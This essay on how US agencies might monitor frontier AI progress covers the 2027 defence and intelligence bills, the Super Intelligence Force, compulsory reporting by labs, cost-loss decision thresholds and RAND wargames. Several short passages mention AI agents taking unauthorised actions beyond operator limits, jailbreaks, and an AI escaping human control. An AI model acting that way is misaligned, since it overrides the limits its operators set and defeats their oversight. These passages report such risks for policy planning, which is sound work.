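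The text is a proposal that Harrigan submitted to the House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments the whole House may debate. It will bind the Pentagon only if it becomes part of the final defence act for 2027. In November, lawmakers were still pressing for changes to the year-end defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The House and Senate intelligence committees also each wrote an intelligence bill for 2027. The House committee approved its version on 20 July. That bill would create a chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community, expand the NSA's AI security centre and require more sharing of information on AI threats. It would also make agencies tell Congress how much they spend on open-source intelligence, which they gather from public material such as company papers, patents and job advertisements. Much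 of the evidence on Chinese AI comes from such material. But the previous year's final law left out similar reforms, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*.

The Senate bill reached the chamber's calendar on 20 May. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) explains the bill's 11 sections on AI. One would require the DNI to analyse the risks of an AI export licence at least 90 days before the Commerce Department grants it, so officials would have to look at the evidence on copying and Chinese demand before each decision to sell. Another would start a three-year pilot in which the NSA shares threat intelligence with frontier developers. The bill would also write Directive 203's analytic standards into law.

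The committee also wants counterintelligence officials to ask AI companies to voluntarily share information about misuse of their products by foreign adversaries, break-ins, illicit copying of models, sabotage and other suspicious foreign activity. The list does not include the abilities of a company's own next model. The Senate bill would create a task force to warn of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, but it has no equivalent for a sudden change in AI.

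Both intelligence bills left committee, but the two chambers must still agree on a single text before it can become law. Any bill that the present Congress doesn't pass will lapse when the new one meets in January 2027.

### Reports of accidents and reports of progress

The DNI now has a domestic AI role too. In October 2026 President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate AI policy, and put the DNI, Jay Clayton, in charge. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, will build a system for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards).

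The reporting system depends on promises for now. AI executives signed an accord at the White House in September, agreeing to internal evaluations, outside audits and board reviews. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* notes that the task force's charter reportedly covers whether the law should require laboratories to report breaches. The task force did not discuss new rules at its first meeting, however. Senator Mark Warner complained in MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* that nobody knew whether Clayton's new role would include reviewing the most advanced models.

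The day after the charter, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling accidents during AI training and testing. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits its operator set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives unauthorised financial transactions as an example. The recommended steps include telling the government.

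Incident reports would be useful for safety, but they are a poor measure of progress. If a model doubled the speed of AI research without causing an incident, the government would receive no report. The number of reports could also rise because companies were running more agents or had got better at detecting incidents. An agency tracking progress at the frontier would need regular figures, including for months without incidents.

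### Britain, the Five Eyes and Europe

Britain's AI Security Institute is a better example of public monitoring. It belongs to the government's science department, publishes its estimates of how far open-weight models trail the leading models, and can work with CAISI, as it did on Kimi K3. But Britain has little power over laboratories in California, so the institute needs their goodwill even more than American officials do. If an American company stopped cooperating, Britain might have to wait until the company released its models publicly or rely on the American government.

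Britain belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In June 2026, Axios reported that leaders from the alliance had warned that AI models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. This was a strategic warning in the usual sense, because it told governments and companies to prepare for something that hadn't happened yet. It would have been more useful if it had included a measure. "Months" could mean three or eleven, and people could disagree about how large an increase in attacks counts as dramatic. The leaders could have named a test, such as an AI system completing a realistic attack on a company network in most attempts, and estimated the probability of that happening by the end of the year.

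The European Union doesn't belong to this alliance as a bloc. In the RAND study *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) find that Europe lacks sufficient strategic awareness of frontier progress and that the plans of the EU and its member states are fragmented. They think AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They recommend that a senior figure with both technical credibility and political standing lead an "AGI Preparedness Report" and deliver it within about six months.

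A report like that could get the attention of European leaders, who would discuss it at a dedicated meeting. It would also go out of date quickly. One finished in December 2025 would have missed the acceleration at OpenAI early the next year. Europe would gain more if the report's writers stayed on to update it.

### Should companies have to report?

The first argument for compulsory reporting is that companies are most likely to withhold information when officials most need it, which is when a company has a large lead, a dangerous model or a quarrel with the government. Companies also choose different measures, so even honest voluntary reports may not show a trend. Under a legal duty, every developer would fill in the same form on the same date. Intelligence agencies could also use the answers without anyone having to spy on an American firm.

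In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, along with the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even if it had stayed in force, the threshold would have missed most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, which were trained with fewer operations. A better rule would apply to any developer whose best model scored within a certain distance of the frontier, however little computing power it used.

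The report could be short. Analysts would gain most from the date each large model finished training, its loss on an agreed text, its scores on tests of AI research, and how widely the company's staff were using it. Leading developers already calculate most of these figures, so the cost to them would be small. The government would have to spend more, because someone has to check the figures and CAISI's present budget wouldn't pay for many people qualified to do it. David Sacks and other White House advisers have warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models. This is a strong objection to making companies wait for approval, but they could file a quarterly report without delaying a release.

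Secrecy is a more serious problem, because a single office that held every laboratory's unreleased results would be an obvious target for Chinese spies. They could learn which company to steal from and how urgently Beijing needed to respond. The office could limit the damage from a breach by collecting scores and dates but not weights or training methods. Intelligence agencies need only a combined figure for the American frontier to estimate the capability lag, so the office could give them that instead of each company's results.

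Companies also have reason to fear how officials would use the information. The Defense Department has labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic has sued to overturn the decision. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that the June executive order could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware. Compulsory reporting would give companies more to fear unless the law barred officials from using the reports in contract or licensing disputes.

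The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on developers for money. They could also check companies' quarterly figures.

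Civil liberties groups worry about surveillance. The June memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance, but EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses it of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The risk depends on what companies hand over. Unlike a model's test scores, evidence of distillation contains information about the model's users. A company has to examine its customers' requests to find accounts that are copying a model, and many of those customers are Americans. A reporting law should therefore treat progress and distillation separately, with much stricter limits on reporting distillation.

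The Senate bill would tighten the limits on domestic work in general by confining the legal definition of "intelligence" to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, and by confirming that the DNI has no police or subpoena powers. These are sensible protections against political abuse, but they could make it harder for the DNI's analysts to study the pace of AI, because a breakthrough in San Francisco isn't a foreign threat. Giving the job to a civilian body such as CAISI would avoid this problem if CAISI had enough money and independence.

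AI companies might become less open if a government used legal demands for every exchange of information. Companies tend to answer such demands with the minimum their lawyers allow, whereas METR's voluntary project gave it access to models' unedited reasoning. A government would do better to require a few basic figures and leave deeper investigations voluntary. Analysts would then still have a consistent series of data if a company withdrew from the voluntary work.

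The next Congress may try the blunter method of subpoenaing AI companies' records, which a committee can do without a new law. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. But a committee would get only the figures for the period it asked about, so it would have to ask again to find out whether progress had since sped up.

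## When should a change in the odds change policy?

To decide whether to act on a probability, officials also need to know what they would give up by acting. A 30% chance of rain, for example, is a good reason to carry an umbrella but a poor reason to cancel a wedding.

### The cost of acting and the loss it averts

Meteorologists have long used a simple rule for this problem. Let C be the cost of a precaution, which people pay whether or not the danger is real. Let L be the loss that the precaution would avert if the danger is real. If the danger has probability p, doing nothing costs p × L on average. Acting is cheaper when C is less than p × L, so the rule is:

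act when p > C ÷ L

In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, and so is worth taking whenever the chance of bad weather is above 10%.

Suppose a package of cyber and biological defences costs 1 unit, which could be tens of billions of dollars, and would avert a loss of 4 units if superintelligence arrives while China is racing. The defences are worth building if the probability of that scenario is above 1 ÷ 4, or 25%. In the eight-world example, the scenario occurs in Worlds 1 and 3, and the new evidence raised their combined probability from 20% to 30%. At 20%, the average loss from doing nothing is 0.8 units, which is less than the defences cost. At 30%, it is 1.2 units, so the government should build them.

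The joint probability is only slightly above the threshold. If the analysts had put the chance that China is racing at 30% instead of 40%, the same evidence would have left the joint probability at 22.5%, below the threshold. If they had assumed that Beijing is more likely to race when superintelligence is coming, as in the linked version of the example, the joint probability would have been 30% before any evidence arrived, so the government should already have started. Officials can learn more by checking whether all reasonable estimates fall on the same side of the threshold than by arguing over one figure.

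L counts only the loss that the measure would prevent. If the total loss is 8 and the defences would stop half of it, L is 4. Each measure therefore needs its own threshold. A new Manhattan Project suits only World 1, whose final probability was 7.5%, so it would have to prevent a loss more than 13 times its cost.

Analysts can estimate p, but C and L depend on what a country values and how much risk it will accept. Elected leaders should set those two figures, because an analyst who chooses the threshold as well as estimating the probability is making policy.

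### What the simple rule leaves out

The simple rule assumes that a precaution works at once, that nobody can recover its cost and that it does no harm if the danger was never real. The threshold changes a lot when officials drop these assumptions one at a time, even if the cost stays at 1 and the loss at 4.

| Feature of the measure | Calculation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Simple case | 1 ÷ 4 | 25% |
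| The government can recover half the cost if the danger isn't real | 0.5 ÷ 3.5 | 14% |
| There is an even chance of finishing too late | 1 ÷ 2 | 50% |
| It does extra harm of 2 if the danger isn't real | 3 ÷ 6 | 50% |

When safeguards take a long time to build, that is a reason to start early, because the same money buys less protection after a late start. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, point out that governments need years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and draft flexible laws. If they wait until the risks are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response.

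An agreement with China to hold back on AGI would also need early preparation. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses a game-theory model in which each state first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry. The two states then choose repeatedly whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. As AGI seems to get closer, less time remains to punish cheating, so the risk of detection deters less. A government that can't monitor its own AI companies can't prove that it is complying, and the US government still depends mostly on information that American laboratories volunteer.

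Analysts who expect their estimate of the odds to rise already have a reason to raise it, and should do so now. If the odds rose by 10 points this year, officials should not allow for building time by extending the trend and planning for another 10 next year.

Reversibility matters just as much. Washington could tighten its chip controls in November 2026 after loosening them in January, but it can't take back any chips that reached China in between. It can still approve a sale after refusing one, which is an argument for caution about selling. But a refusal can also drive Chinese buyers to Huawei permanently. Laws are often harder to undo than export rules. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 American law on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it.

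Waiting for better evidence can be worthwhile even when the probability is above the threshold. At 30%, acting now costs 1. Suppose officials could instead wait six months for a test that is right 80% of the time, and build the defences only if the result is positive. They would pay for the defences in 38% of cases and suffer the loss undefended in 6%, for an average cost of 0.38 + 0.24, or 0.62. If the danger is real, however, the defences might come too late because of the delay. Acting now is better if the chance of that is above about 53%.

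The first deliveries of Huawei's new training chip and the next base models from OpenAI and Anthropic should soon provide some useful evidence. Waiting a few months for it could be sensible, but waiting indefinitely for certainty would not be.

False alarms waste money and can also make people ignore later warnings. Even perfectly calibrated forecasts produce them. If analysts issue ten warnings at 30% each, about seven will come to nothing, and officials who don't expect this will think the analysts were wrong seven times. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith extend the simple rule to include the share of people who heed a warning. The best threshold is still C ÷ L if that share never changes, but it is higher if false alarms make people stop listening. Raising the threshold slightly sacrifices little, because warnings close to it save almost nothing, and it makes people readier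 to act on the serious ones.

The rule is least helpful when the possible loss is enormous. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost without limit on their capacity to regulate AI, even if a given measure has a 95% chance of being wasted. A measure with a 5% chance of helping passes the rule if it would prevent a loss more than 20 times its cost, so almost any measure passes if the possible loss is a catastrophe. Officials who accept this argument still have to compare measures, because their time and the number of experts they have are limited.

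### Why officials should fix triggers in advance

If officials choose a threshold after the odds have moved, they already know which decision each threshold would produce. A minister who had just approved chip sales to China could justify setting it at 35% to avoid reversing that approval. Setting the threshold beforehand also leaves time to arrange the money and legal powers. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts* reports that participants in 26 games about economic and social disruption recommended emergency spending powers that governments authorise in advance and that take effect when job losses pass a set level. Congress could authorise emergency spending on biological defences in the same way.

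A trigger can still fail if it measures the wrong thing. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought that definitions of AI based on benchmarks were poorly suited to judging strategic risk. They preferred to look at abilities, such as automating a substantial part of research or working independently for long periods. A benchmark trigger could go off because developers had trained for the test. Ability triggers avoid that problem, but agencies may disagree on what counts as a "substantial" part of research.

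If an estimate moved back and forth between 24% and 26%, a government with a single threshold of 25% would keep starting and stopping its defences. It could instead start building at 30% and stop only if the estimate fell below 15%. Triggers go out of date as costs change, so officials should reapprove them every year. The danger may also arrive by a route that no trigger covers.

When the estimate reaches the trigger, cheap and reversible steps, such as releasing money for more testing, can start automatically. For dangerous steps, such as sabotaging a Chinese data centre, the trigger should only require leaders to reopen the decision.

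### Two Moonshots

A RAND exercise called Two Moonshots shows how people decide when they have no agreed trigger. Predd and colleagues ran it six times. Participants advised the American president in a discussion led by someone playing the National Security Advisor. The exercise opened with intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months, about twice what Goldman Sachs expected four big Chinese technology companies to invest in 2026. In the second turn, a leading American AI company said it had passed a performance threshold that amounted to AGI and asked for direct government support.

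Participants often recommended capital investment and looser energy rules. They also saw a case for giving American laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed about China. Those most worried about falling behind wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's, while those more worried about the technology itself were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

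Much of this disagreement was about L rather than p. Everyone knew from the opening reports that China was racing, so better intelligence on Beijing's intentions would not have led the two camps to agree. Participants needed to know whether the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage, and they wanted the government to be able to assess that quickly.

They also struggled to judge the technical claims, including whether China's 12-month timetable was realistic and whether the American company really had AGI. Girven, whose RAND team runs the exercises, adds that participants saw a need for better ways to work with the laboratories, faster threat analysis and the ability to act at short notice.

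Ordinary monitoring could have supplied some of the information participants lacked. An agency that had tracked Huawei's production and the chips smuggled into China could have estimated how much computing power $200 billion would buy in a year. CAISI could have tested the American model. But neither the estimate nor the test could have shown how long an advantage would last.

*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes a related RAND exercise, also with six sessions. In the scenario, American spies begin to lose access to Chinese networks because a new Chinese AI system is repairing security flaws at unprecedented speed. Cyberattacks then hit American industry and Taiwan, and nobody can tell whether Beijing, an AI outside its operators' control or someone else is responsible.

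Many participants wanted to sabotage the Chinese system, or to exploit the remaining access before it disappeared. But they had no reliable intelligence on what the system could do or how far comparable American models had progressed. Several thought in "use-it-or-lose-it" terms. People who think they are about to lose their options see little value in waiting for better evidence, even when the evidence they have is poor.

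### A base case with hedges

Sullivan and Feldman propose planning for the most likely world and hedging against the others, a strategy that depends heavily on monitoring. They expect computing power, electricity, robotics, basic research and skilled people to matter in most worlds, so some measures need no trigger. But the rest of the plan has to change when a different world becomes the most likely, and a government that notices late will be following the wrong plan.

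The proposed signal for reconsidering policy is that a different world begins to look most likely. This signal would have missed the shift in the eight-world example. World 4, in which China is not racing, started tied with World 8 as the most likely and ended clearly ahead. A government with World 4 as its base case would have had no reason to change it, even though the odds of superintelligence with a racing China had passed 25%. The hedges are meant to cover such cases, but officials would need a separate threshold for each hedge to know when to pay for it.

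The main objection to the strategy is that it is too hard for a government to carry out. Officials have to keep eight plans ready, notice when the odds change and switch plans in time. If China raced in secret, they might never see the evidence for switching.

### Assuming the worst

The case for worst-case planning is that leaders have often seen a danger growing and still not planned for its most difficult form. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, cite the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, each of which upset a president's plans. Their advice is milder than the title suggests, since they want leaders to debate AI strategies with humility, be ready to adapt and take practical steps now.

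This approach needs less monitoring at the start, because a terrible outcome can justify preparation even if it is unlikely. Monitoring matters more later, when leaders have to decide whether to carry out a plan or stop funding it.

Worst-case planning can also provoke the race it is meant to prepare for, so a policy designed for World 1 could turn World 2 into World 1. Jim Mitre, who directs work on global risks at RAND, says in its *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025) that an American Manhattan Project for AGI makes sense if the only aim is to stay ahead. But it might spur China to race as well. Beijing would probably take such a project as a sign that Washington thinks superintelligence is near.

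If both governments believe that the first to reach superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, each has a reason not just to race but to attack before the other gets there. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), argues that stability depends less on how close AGI really is than on what leaders believe about it. An exaggerated American forecast could therefore do harm even if nobody in Washington acted on it.

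In the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that the worst case is as bad as people fear. He expects nuclear weapons to keep deterring invasion, so a country that reached AGI first could not safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, the averted loss L in the simple rule is smaller. Reducing L from 4 to 2, for example, would raise the threshold from 25% to 50%. Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups who might use AI to make biological weapons, and defences against such weapons would be useful whether or not China is racing.

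Governments can take some measures to prepare for the worst without provoking rivals. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked the Senate to consider contingency plans for events such as an AI escaping human control or China taking a surprise lead. A written plan costs little and is unlikely to alarm Beijing, whereas a crash programme would be hard to hide.

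### Riding it out

Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy, AGI Rideout, that is meant to work whatever course AI takes and doesn't try to win the race or slow it down. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), they compare the years ahead to running unmapped rapids. The government's main job is to keep the boat upright, because it has limited control over the speed of progress and can't see far downstream.

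They took the name from nuclear strategy, where it meant being able to absorb an attack without having to respond at once. In the 1950s, each superpower feared that a surprise attack could disarm it. By the late 1960s, both had forces that could survive one, so leaders in a crisis had less reason to rush. Frelinger and Mueller expect a more resilient AI industry and better military defences to give leaders more time in the same way. The participants who wanted to use their cyber access before they lost it might have been more patient if they had trusted American defences to hold.

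Rideout depends less on monitoring than the other two strategies. Leaders could begin it without knowing which of the eight worlds they were in, but they would still need intelligence on which weapons China was developing and who was behind an attack.

Mueller's own chapter in the RAND collection contains the most serious objection. Governments pay for most defences up front, and tighter security can slow research. An attacker could target chip factories, power lines, software or researchers, so protecting some of them may achieve little if others stay exposed. If a narrow lead is decisive, as it might be in World 1, the United States could lose that lead by spending money and time on protection.

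Some defences could also make restraint harder. Hiding data centres protects them from missiles, but makes it harder for Beijing to check that they aren't being used for a secret sprint. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. That combination would favour defences that don't depend on secrecy, such as spare capacity and backup power.

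A government could combine parts of all three strategies. It could start now on defences that are cheap or useful in most scenarios, and write contingency plans for the worst ones. It could hold back crash programmes and other provocative measures until the odds are much higher, and leaders could agree on the triggers for those measures before they know what the evidence will show.
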